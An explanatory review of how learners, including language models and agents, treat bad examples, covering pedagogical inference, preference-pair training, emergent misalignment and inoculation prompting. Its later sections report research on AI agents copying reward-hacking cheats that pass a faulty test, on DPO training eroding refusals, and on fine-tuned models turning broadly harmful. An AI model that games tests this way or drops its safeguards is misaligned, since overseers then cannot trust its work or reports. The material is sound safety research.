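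People seem to benefit somewhat from assuming that a demonstration is meant to teach. Ho and colleagues showed new participants the same tile demonstrations and told some of them that the person was trying to show which colours were safe. This multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.14. Seeing a demonstration by someone who had been teaching multiplied the odds by 1.5. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), a fuller account of the work, reports no significant interaction between what participants were told and whether the demonstrator had been teaching. So there was no clear sign that expecting a teacher backfired when the person had only been doing the task, although a small effect would have been hard to detect.

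### What carries over to deliberate failures

The people in these experiments walked across safe tiles to show they were safe. When a teacher walks across a dangerous tile as a warning, the second step of the proof can fail. In the two-colour version of the tile game, a literal robot that saw someone cross orange became less inclined to think orange was dangerous. A teacher who gives that robot an unmarked warning does worse than someone who simply walks to the goal, so the ranking no longer follows from the proof.

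If the teacher marks the demonstration as bad and the robot understands the mark, the proof can apply again. The robot can then accept that the route is bad without assuming anything about why she chose it. A learner that is unsure why an example was chosen can safely ignore the choice, as long as it still takes the mark into account. For the purchasing assistant, this means using the weak-sampling reading of the 4-dollar purchase and concluding only that 4 dollars is too much.

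Accuracy is also a poor measure when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a script happened to pick the rejected 4-dollar purchase. An assistant that assumes a perfect teacher chose it concludes that the limit is 3 dollars, and is right one time in three. An assistant that considers limits of 1, 2 and 3 dollars equally likely is just as accurate if it has to name one. But the first assistant will buy things for 3 dollars and break the rule two times in three.

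Milli and Dragan compare two robots that each commit to one reading, though they also tried a mixed model as a repair. The assistant doesn't have to commit to either reading.

### Spending under a mixed reading

Let $q$ be the probability, before the assistant sees the record, that a perfect teacher is choosing it. Otherwise a script picks one of the ten purchases at random. A perfect teacher shows the 4-dollar purchase only if the limit is 3, and then always does. The script shows it one time in ten whatever the limit is. The assistant's belief in a limit of 3 is therefore

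$$P(k=3 \mid 4) = \frac{q + 0.1(1-q)}{q + 0.3(1-q)}$$

This is 0.33 when $q$ is 0. It rises to 0.51 with only a 10% chance of a teacher because, if the limit were 3, the teacher would have been ten times as likely as the script to show this purchase.

The assistant's best choice depends on the stakes. Suppose it gains 1 point from an allowed purchase and loses 10 from a forbidden one. If $p$ is the probability that a purchase is allowed, buying is worthwhile when $p > 10(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 10/11 (about 0.91).

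| $q$ | Chance that 2 dollars is allowed | Chance that 3 dollars is allowed | Spend up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 dollar |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1 dollar |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 2 dollars |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 3 dollars |

The assistant should start spending 2 dollars when $q$ reaches about 0.44, and 3 dollars when it reaches about 0.66. At $q = 0.1$, it thinks the limit is probably 3 but should still act as if the limit were 1. If a forbidden purchase lost only 1 point, the assistant could start spending 3 dollars when $q$ reaches about 0.09.

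These thresholds assume a perfect teacher. If the assistant is certain that the manager chose the record, but thinks she only mildly prefers better examples ($\alpha = 1$), the chance that 2 dollars is allowed is 0.79, so the assistant should stay at 1 dollar. At $\alpha = 4$ it could go up to 2 dollars but not 3. To justify spending more, the assistant therefore needs to know both that the manager meant to teach and that she chose carefully.

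### Learning about the teacher from the examples

The example is evidence about where it came from. Before the assistant knows the limit, a perfect teacher has a 1 in 9 chance of showing a rejected 4-dollar purchase. The script has only a 1 in 30 chance, because it often picks purchases that are allowed. If $q$ was 0.5 before the example was shown, the probability that a teacher chose the record is now 0.77.

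Suppose the same source provides a second record, a rejected purchase of 7 dollars. A perfect teacher would not show both records, because the rejection at 4 dollars already implies that 7 would be rejected. The assistant should conclude that the source isn't a perfect teacher, and its belief in a limit of 3 should go back to 0.33. An assistant that had started out certain of a perfect teacher would have considered it impossible to see both records. Freedman and colleagues say that a robot in this position should fall back on a safe default policy.

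Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this kind of joint inference on a very similar problem. A person points to one screw that counts as short, and a robot has to sort the rest into short and long. The person may be pointing to any short screw, or to roughly the longest one that still counts as short. The robot updates its beliefs about the cut-off and the person's strategy together:

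$$b'(\theta, \varphi) \propto P(u \mid \theta, \varphi)\; b(\theta, \varphi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the cut-off, $\varphi$ is the strategy and $u$ is the screw the person pointed to. In simulations, this robot made fewer sorting mistakes than robots that always assumed one strategy. Losey and O'Malley also tested a robot that gave each strategy a fixed probability of one half, although 90% of people pointed to the longest short screw. It did worse than a robot that assumed everyone did so. The robot that kept updating started with the same wrong probabilities, but after repeated rounds it did as well as one that knew each person's strategy.

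All the people were simulated, and each used one of the two strategies the robot knew about and never switched. Real teachers would be harder for the robot to learn from, as they were for Milli and Dragan's robot. *Communication in Action* is somewhat encouraging, because a model that was uncertain whether people were teaching assigned teaching a higher probability when they were.

### Signs that a lesson has gone wrong

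Careless teachers leave out things they know. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues asked 1,024 adults to rate a cartoon teacher who discovered some or all of a gadget's four functions and then demonstrated some or all of those he had found. People gave lower ratings to a teacher who knew four functions and showed two than to one who showed the only two he knew. Whether he showed useful functions, such as the weather report, or trivial ones, such as a beep, affected the ratings only if he had held something back.

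To recognise carelessness, the learner needs some idea of what the teacher knew. If the manager has read all the petty cash records and still picks a rejected purchase of 8 dollars as her example when a rejected one of 4 dollars was on the same page, the assistant should infer less from her choice. But her choice is little evidence of how careful she is if the 8 dollar purchase was the only rejection she had seen.

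A teacher may also be unsure of the rule herself. The Alignment Forum post *learning known information when the information is not* objects that the shared-reward game assumes a person knows her own reward function. It argues that real people have clear preferences only within partial mental models of the world that work in standard situations. A manager may have a firm view about stamps and coffee but none about a taxi in a snowstorm. If she accepts a 6-dollar purchase one week and rejects a similar 4-dollar one the next, no spending limit fits both decisions, so the assistant should question its list of possible rules before it blames her choice of examples.

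*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* describes two ways a teacher can misjudge a robot. A teacher who underestimates the robot keeps giving demonstrations much like the earlier ones, and its performance barely changes. A teacher who overestimates it stops too soon, leaving situations it can't handle. The robot can detect the repetition by itself, but the gaps may not show up until it fails.

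When there are several teachers, the learner can compare them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) estimate how far the reward each teacher seems to pursue differs from the true one, and how consistently she pursues it. Inconsistent teachers count for less. But if all the teachers share a bias, the method can't distinguish it from the true reward. It would also treat a teacher who deliberately acts out a mistake as having strange preferences, so it might discount the warning but wouldn't learn from it.

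A misleading teacher is the hardest to detect because she doesn't have to say anything false. If the limit is 1 dollar and the manager wants to get the assistant into trouble, she can show it a purchase of 10 dollars, correctly marked as bad. An assistant that trusts her to pick the clearest example will conclude that the limit is 9 dollars, while one that ignores her choice will learn nothing and go on spending 1 dollar. The assistant has reason to suspect deception if it follows her lessons carefully and keeps getting into trouble in a way that suits her. A single episode could just as well be an honest misjudgement.

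### When to ask

The assistant can often resolve this uncertainty by asking. Suppose it could make a single 3-dollar purchase, and let $p$ again be the chance that this is allowed. If it would otherwise hold back, asking gains 1 point when the purchase is allowed, so the answer is worth $p$ points on average. If it would otherwise buy, asking saves 10 points when the purchase isn't allowed, so the answer is worth $10(1-p)$ points on average.

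The answer is worth 0.33 points at $q = 0$, 0.85 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.22 at $q = 0.9$. Its value peaks at about 0.91 at the threshold of 0.66, where the assistant is undecided between buying and holding back. If interrupting the manager loses half a point, the assistant should ask whenever $q$ is between about 0.09 and 0.79. Below that range the purchase is too unlikely to be allowed to justify asking, and above it the assistant can be confident enough to buy without asking. With ten such purchases ahead and nobody correcting it in between, it should ask unless $q$ is above about 0.98.

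The assistant could instead ask the manager whether she picked the record for it. At $q = 0.5$, her answer is worth 0.77 points for this purchase, slightly less than the answer to a direct question about the 3 dollars. But knowing why she showed the record would also help the assistant interpret whatever she shows it next.

A third possibility is for the learner to tell the teacher what it has concluded. In one experiment in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, 30 people without a robotics background taught a robot arm to get through a maze. In some rounds, they could see the paths the robot would now take, with successes in green and failures in red. Across this and a second experiment, feedback and guidance of this kind improved teaching efficiency (how much of the task the robot learned per demonstration) by roughly 169–180% over unguided teaching.

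The assistant could write to the manager, "I take this to mean that I can spend up to 3 dollars without asking." If she had misjudged what the assistant knew, or if a script had sent the record, she could correct this reading before the assistant spent anything. If she wanted to mislead the assistant, she would agree, so an assistant with reason to distrust her should check with someone else or look for purchases of 2 and 3 dollars that the company has accepted.

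## Bad examples in prompts and preference pairs

If the purchasing assistant is a language model, it can encounter a bad example in two common ways. Someone can put the rejected chair order in its *prompt*, the text it reads before it answers. Or a developer can train it on a *preference pair*, two answers to the same request with a label showing which is better. Neither method trains the model to produce the bad example.

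### Wrong answers beside right ones

Prompts often include a few worked examples of the task. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models prompts with eight solved maths problems. Some prompts had only correct solutions, while others put a wrong solution before each correct one, with or without an explanation of the mistake. In one problem, a box holds four bags of cookies, and the wrong solution divides the calories in a bag by four instead of multiplying by four.

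The wrong solutions came from weaker models, and Alazraki and colleagues used the first ones they found. Still, adding them without explanations raised average accuracy on new problems by 1.6 percentage points. The effect varied a lot. One model's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 86.3% on school arithmetic, while another's fell from 77.6% to 70.1% on a different set of problems. The longer prompt doesn't seem to explain the gains, because six extra correct examples usually helped less. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that bad examples in prompts do less for weaker models, but the weakest of the seven models Alazraki and colleagues tested improved on all four sets of problems.

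*LC-ICL* (You, Yan and Zhao, 2026) used wrong answers to help models find names in a text and work out how they are related. For each test sentence, the method found a similar sentence that the model had got wrong and added it to the prompt. With the larger of the two models, this raised the F1 score on all eight datasets, by 2 to 18 points. But each wrong answer came with the right one, and this extra correct example may account for some of the improvement.

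Bad examples are much less useful without good ones. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) asked models to find a statement that stays true each time a loop in a program runs. These are the shares of problems they solved:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 21% |
| Correct answers | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong answers, with the reason they fail | 34% | 23% |
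| Both | 71% | 68% |

(The paper's text gives 61% for GPT-4o with both.) The paper's explanation is that wrong statements are so numerous that ruling one out gives the model little guidance. The assistant has the same problem if the company approves only one supplier in 1,000.

### Whether explaining the error helps

On average, the explanations in Alazraki and colleagues' prompts didn't help. Models did better without them in 88% of comparisons, and on new problems the prompts with explanations did slightly worse than those with only correct solutions. The models could apparently work out the mistakes themselves. When they judged other solutions and gave reasons, human raters scored the reasons 0.98 out of 2 if the prompt had contained wrong solutions without explanations, 1.01 if it had contained explanations too, and 0.68 if it had contained only correct solutions.

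You et al. found that a short label, such as "correct entities, incorrect relation", worked better than a one-sentence explanation on seven of the eight datasets, by up to 12 points. The explanation worked better on the eighth, which had essentially one type of relation, so error categories added little. Adding definitions of the labels generally made the results worse.

In both studies the right answer was next to the wrong one, so a model could find the fault by comparing them, as Winston's program did with its arches. An explanation might matter more when the model has no right answer to compare. The explanations in these studies covered only what was wrong with the answer, and neither study tested whether it helps to tell the model why someone chose that answer as an example.

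### Mistakes that the model copies

Prompts also contain mistakes that nobody intended as examples. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong answer either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, without marking it as wrong. Performance fell by 38% on maths problems and 40% on coding, even for models such as GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, and the models often repeated the mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar effect in long tasks, where models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Using a larger model didn't fix this.

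The damage depends on the task and the number of mistakes. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), accuracy fell by nearly half when the prompt contained 40 wrong worked examples. *MIR-Bench* (2025) had 15 models infer a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. With 64 pairs, accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight were wrong. Telling the models that some pairs were wrong, or exactly how many, generally made no significant difference. Neither warning identified the wrong pairs, so both were much weaker than a mark on each bad example.

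When a language model's call to a software tool fails, the surrounding program usually copies the call into the prompt, along with an error message that marks it as a mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that this made six small models more likely to repeat the call. Among four possible calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

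Gumaan split the change into two parts by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. If $a$ is the failed call and $C$ is the prompt before it:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{\pi(a \mid C)} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}{\pi(a \mid C)} + \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of having the call's text in the prompt, and the second is the effect of marking it as a failure. The text accounted for 83% of the change. The mark made repetition slightly more likely with tool calls and slightly less likely when the models were repairing programs.

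Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the copying effect. It therefore seems safer to describe a bad example to a small model than to quote it. The effect was weaker in the larger models tested, though even those were tiny by current standards.

### Lessons that agents write for themselves

Some AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) write notes on their failures and read them before the next task. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), notes from failed runs helped more than notes from successful ones, and notes from both helped most. But when the agent had the notes without the evidence behind them, notes from failed runs alone also caused the most regressions, at about 9%.

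The form of the notes seems to matter too. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that summaries of what happened worked best when they came from successes, while general principles worked best for one model when they came from failures. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026), access to failures improved an agent's decisions somewhat, but most of the agent's overall improvement came without that access.

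An agent can also learn a lesson from bad luck. In examples from *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the better of two tools failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson that recommended switching to the other tool after an error, and a model that read this lesson picked the worse tool first in the next run. These are individual cases and don't show how often this happens. The assistant made a similar mistake when it inferred a $500 limit from a record that a script picked at random.

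### A cheat in the team's records

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that saw bad examples in their teammates' work. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade code written just to pass that test and told them to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish. They could also read a shared record of teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In many of the experiments, Vaid planted the cheating code in this record, but it appeared to the agents as ordinary entries, and nothing suggested that anyone had chosen it as a lesson.

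Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In live teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection against copying. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

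Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows an agent both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, since the example contains working code that passes the faulty test. When the cheat is marked as rejected, the agent no longer sees that cheating is allowed, but it can still see how to do it. The label was also ambiguous, because in the live teams the automatic check rejected honest code too, for failing the faulty test. An agent that saw "rejected" therefore couldn't tell from the label alone that cheating was the reason.

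A clearer message worked better. When the record had no labels, a teammate's warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid came closest to testing the effect of stating why the record was there by adding a header that said the record was for information and only described what teammates had done. The header reduced copying in GPT-4.1 from 86% to 80%, while a note that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%. However, the header didn't say that the cheat was bad, and the record still labelled the cheat "accepted". Vaid didn't test a cheat presented as a deliberate warning, so the results don't show how agents would treat one.

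### What a preference pair teaches

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs. Let $x$ be the request, $y^+$ the better answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

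Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how much a given change in the model affects the loss.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms in the brackets. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the model starts with the probabilities in the first row:

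| | Better answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| One possible result | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Another possible result | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

Both results have the same loss because in each the better answer is 15 times as likely as the rejected one. But in the last row the better answer is less likely than it was before training, and the loss doesn't depend on what the model outputs instead.

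This formula suggests that near misses should be informative. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each word, given the words before it. If the better answer is "You may spend up to 500 dollars" and the rejected one is "You may spend up to 900 dollars", the first five words contribute equally to both terms and cancel. The training signal comes from the number and whatever follows it. If the rejected answer is a long, rude paragraph about chairs, the model can reduce the loss by changing the length, tone or topic of its answers, and may learn little about the spending limit.

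Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found some support for this with a different training method. They trained one part of a model on right answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong ones, then compared the probabilities the two parts gave each answer. Plausible wrong answers had more influence than other wrong answers. Training on right answers alone did little to make the plausible wrong ones less likely.

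### When both answers become less likely

With DPO, however, very similar answers can produce the result in the last row of the table. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the better answer's probability *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained small models on a single request with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

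A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training can adjust only how negative the model's answer is, and that "Never" rates 3 on this feature, "No" 2 and "Yes" −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the model in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, towards less negative answers. One full step changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −3, −2 and +2. If their probabilities started at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they become 0.01, 0.24 and 0.75. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

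Real models represent words with long lists of numbers, which training also adjusts, but the principle is similar. When the two answers are very similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with what made the better answer good.

Preference pairs can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse harmful requests. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the rejected answer usually wasn't an example of the behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent. A person shown two refusals would probably take refusing for granted and look for some smaller difference between them.

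Similar wording was a poor guide to which pairs would cause trouble. Razin and colleagues had more success with a score based on the model's internal representations:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the vectors the model produces as it processes the better answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The better answer's probability tended to fall more when the score was higher. A pair that looks like a near miss to a person may therefore be safe to train on, while a pair with quite different wording may not be.

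Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding ordinary training on the better answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

Further work examined the cause and tried to fix the method. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average probabilities of both better and rejected answers fell on test data too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that pairs can interfere with one another, because training on one pair also shifts the probabilities of similar answers in others. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) changes the loss so that the rejected answer has less influence and the better answer's probability can't fall below a bound. This version outperformed the alternatives in the paper's tests, but limited computing power restricted the range of models tested.

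### How far apart the answers should be

Developers often make preference pairs from answers scored by a model or a person, so they must decide how far apart in quality the two answers should be. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the better answer matters most, and that making the rejected one worse adds little once the two are different enough. *AIR* (2025) favours moderate gaps between good answers. Pairs with high scores, such as 9 and 7, led to results 9.35 points better overall than pairs with low scores, such as 3 and 1.

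*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs that differed in the gap between the two answers' scores. On one measure of instruction following, models scored 83.2 after training on gaps of at least three points, 82.9 with gaps of two and 80.9 with gaps of one. The paper attributes the differences to errors by the model that scored the answers. For example, if the error in each score had a standard deviation of one point, that model would put two answers with a true gap of one point in the wrong order about 24% of the time, compared with 2% for a gap of three.

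This is weaker evidence against near misses than it may seem, because two answers can score 7 and 6 without sharing a sentence, or score 9 and 2 when they differ only in a single number. A teacher who adds one serious mistake to a good answer produces a near miss that is much worse than the original, and there is little doubt about which is better.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) approaches the choice by asking what the model still has to learn. If the better answers come from the current model and $\pi^*$ is the model the developer wants, the ideal distribution for rejected answers is, in rearranged form:

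$$\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

This favours answers that the current model gives too often, so it resembles helpful sampling. But the developer would already have to know $\pi^*$.

### Where the reason for the example goes

Even if a developer chooses rejected answers this carefully, the standard DPO loss treats them like any others. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that someone comparing the two answers would prefer $y^+$. This corresponds to the chance of a mark given the behaviour, which a literal learner uses, and the loss has no term for why the teacher picked this pair. The loss is the same whether a manager wrote the rejected answer as a warning or a model produced it by accident. If OpenAI trained a model on its tobacco pair with this loss, the note explaining that the pair is about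 intellectual freedom would have no effect unless OpenAI included it in the training text.

A prompt can state the reason for choosing an example, such as "I chose this order to show you the price limit" next to the chair. None of these studies directly tested whether the model uses that sentence as a clue to the limit. A developer could also include the sentence in the request half of a preference pair. But the pair would then teach the model which answer is better when that sentence is present, and the model might behave differently when the sentence is missing.

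## Training on bad behaviour with its purpose stated

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples. In its simplest form, each example is a request with an answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that request. If the answers are bad, the model learns to produce bad answers. A preference pair also contains a bad answer, but training pushes the model away from it.

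It may also learn more than that. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the purchasing assistant on orders that break the spending limit. An assistant that ignores spending limits would place those orders, but so would one that ignores every company rule or one that sabotages the company whenever it can. The examples therefore don't determine how the assistant will answer a request that has nothing to do with money.

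### The same code for two reasons

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in areas unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends those experiments. In the training examples, a user asks for ordinary help with Python, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and no warning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both became broadly harmful after this training. In the original experiments, models praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell to 47.4%.

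They also trained models on two control datasets:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | Code in the answer | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a programming task | Insecure | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure | Hardly any |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Hardly any |

In the educational dataset, the model learned to produce exactly the same insecure code, with only the request changed. Shafto and colleagues similarly kept the cards the same and changed the story about who had picked them. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the insecure code, so nothing in the data points to an assistant with bad intentions.

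However, the user in the control both gives a good purpose and knows that the code is insecure, having asked for it. Either change could explain the different result. The stated purpose is also only the user's reason for wanting the code, and the data don't include the developer's reason for training on it, which a learner would need in order to treat the code as a lesson.

Dubiński and colleagues then made the test questions resemble the educational models' training data by putting each one between a remark about preparing materials for a class and a note that the request was legitimate. The GPT-4.1 models had given almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but now gave them 7.1% of the time on average. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The effect barely appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. So for GPT-4.1 at least, the stated purpose had confined much of the wider harm to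 conversations that looked like the training data, but hadn't prevented it completely.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

Before fine-tuning, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of author and character from the text it trains on, and later training brings out a helpful assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common explanation in which insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards those characters. The paper argues that the model also gets worse at expressing characters with any subtlety. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly treats fine-tuning as revising the model's hidden estimate of what kind of author produced the data.

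*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. Vetter and colleagues searched four open-weight models for internal features that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened, and found ones related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features also brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

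Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, caused it with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model picks up ill intent from these answers too, but this is a guess, and it is hard to see any ill intent in them.

### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

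Tan and colleagues used this setting to test *inoculation prompting*, a method that they and another group published in October 2025. It has four steps:

1. Collect training examples that show a bad trait, often alongside a good one.
2. Add an instruction to each request that asks for the bad trait.
3. Fine-tune the model on the new requests and the original answers.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

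In a simple test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in both Spanish and capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

In the emergent misalignment experiments, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on the unpopular tastes. The models still wrote insecure code on programming tasks like those in the training data.

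This instruction worked without giving a good purpose for the insecure code, which suggests that the cybersecurity class in Betley and colleagues' control may have mattered mainly because it made insecure code the expected answer. Tan and colleagues found two further similarities between the educational models and inoculated models. The educational models kept writing insecure code about as often as models trained without mention of the class. They also gave some misaligned answers when told "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", as inoculated models do under related prompts.

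Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models could still learn something useful from flawed data. In one of four settings, they trained a small model on programs that passed the one test shown in the request but failed others. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. It had presumably learned to follow the format and write valid code.

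*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the method reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning.

### How much is left to learn

The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answer more probable before training, so training has less to change. The training loss on an answer with probability $p$ is $-\log p$. If insecure code has a probability of 0.01 after a plain request, the loss is 4.61, and if an instruction raises the probability to 0.8, the loss is 0.22. In a simple model that gives each possible answer a score, training raises the target answer's score in proportion to $1-p$, which falls from 0.99 to 0.20.

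Wichers and colleagues write a rough formula for the result:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

The left side is the change in the bad trait when the instruction is absent. On the right, $T^*$ is the level of the trait that training rewards, and $T_s$ is the level that the instruction produces before training. The number $k$ is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is removed.

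Suppose the purchasing assistant overspends on 5% of orders, and a developer trains it on records that overspend 90% of the time. If $k$ is 1, the formula gives:

| Instruction during training | Overspending it produces before training | Overspending afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% |
| Weak | 20% | 75% |
| Strong | 80% | 15% |

Wichers and colleagues found that, in four of the five cases they checked, instructions that produced more of the bad trait before training also better protected the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, so none of them produced any cheating and the comparison wasn't possible.

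Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change its effect. During training, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. An instruction can also keep a model from learning a trait the developer wants. Asking for playful answers during training stopped a model from becoming playful, but also from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm as well.

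Tan and colleagues tested whether the instruction has to describe the fault. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code prevented emergent misalignment, while a very similar one that did not mention them failed to. In another experiment, they first taught a small model to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers, all with the instruction "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish after "You are Bob". When they skipped the first stage, German answers also appeared after "You are Bob". "You are Alice" kept German from spreading to other instructions only if the model already associated Alice with German. A similar test with capital letters showed a weaker effect.

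### What happens inside the model

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation with *preventative steering*, which adds a pattern for the bad trait to the model's internal activity during training. They trained a small model on cruel and manipulative answers and scored how evil it became on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 91.9 with no defence, 31.5 with inoculation and 37.5 with steering.

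They also measured how far training pushed the model's internal state towards the "evil" pattern, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive numbers mean a push towards it. The average was 0.0145 with neutral instructions but only 0.0023 with instructions to give evil answers. Inoculation removed most of the push, as the "less to learn" explanation predicts, while steering reversed it.

But when Grant and colleagues removed this part of the training signal, inoculation still protected the model, so changes to that part can't fully explain the protection. Steering could also protect the model while making the bad answers harder to predict, so making them less surprising isn't the only way to prevent a trait from spreading.

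The two methods differed most when the model already had the trait. After further training on the same kind of data, the "evil" score was 61.0 points lower with steering than with no defence, while inoculation made a difference of only 0.7 points. The inoculation instruction leaves the model little to learn from the data, so training with it also does little to remove a trait the model already has.

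### When the bad behaviour returns

Inoculated models can still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the instruction from training, and sometimes when it means the opposite. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could elicit such answers. Dubiński and colleagues also elicited them with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not elicit them from the original model or from one trained on secure code.

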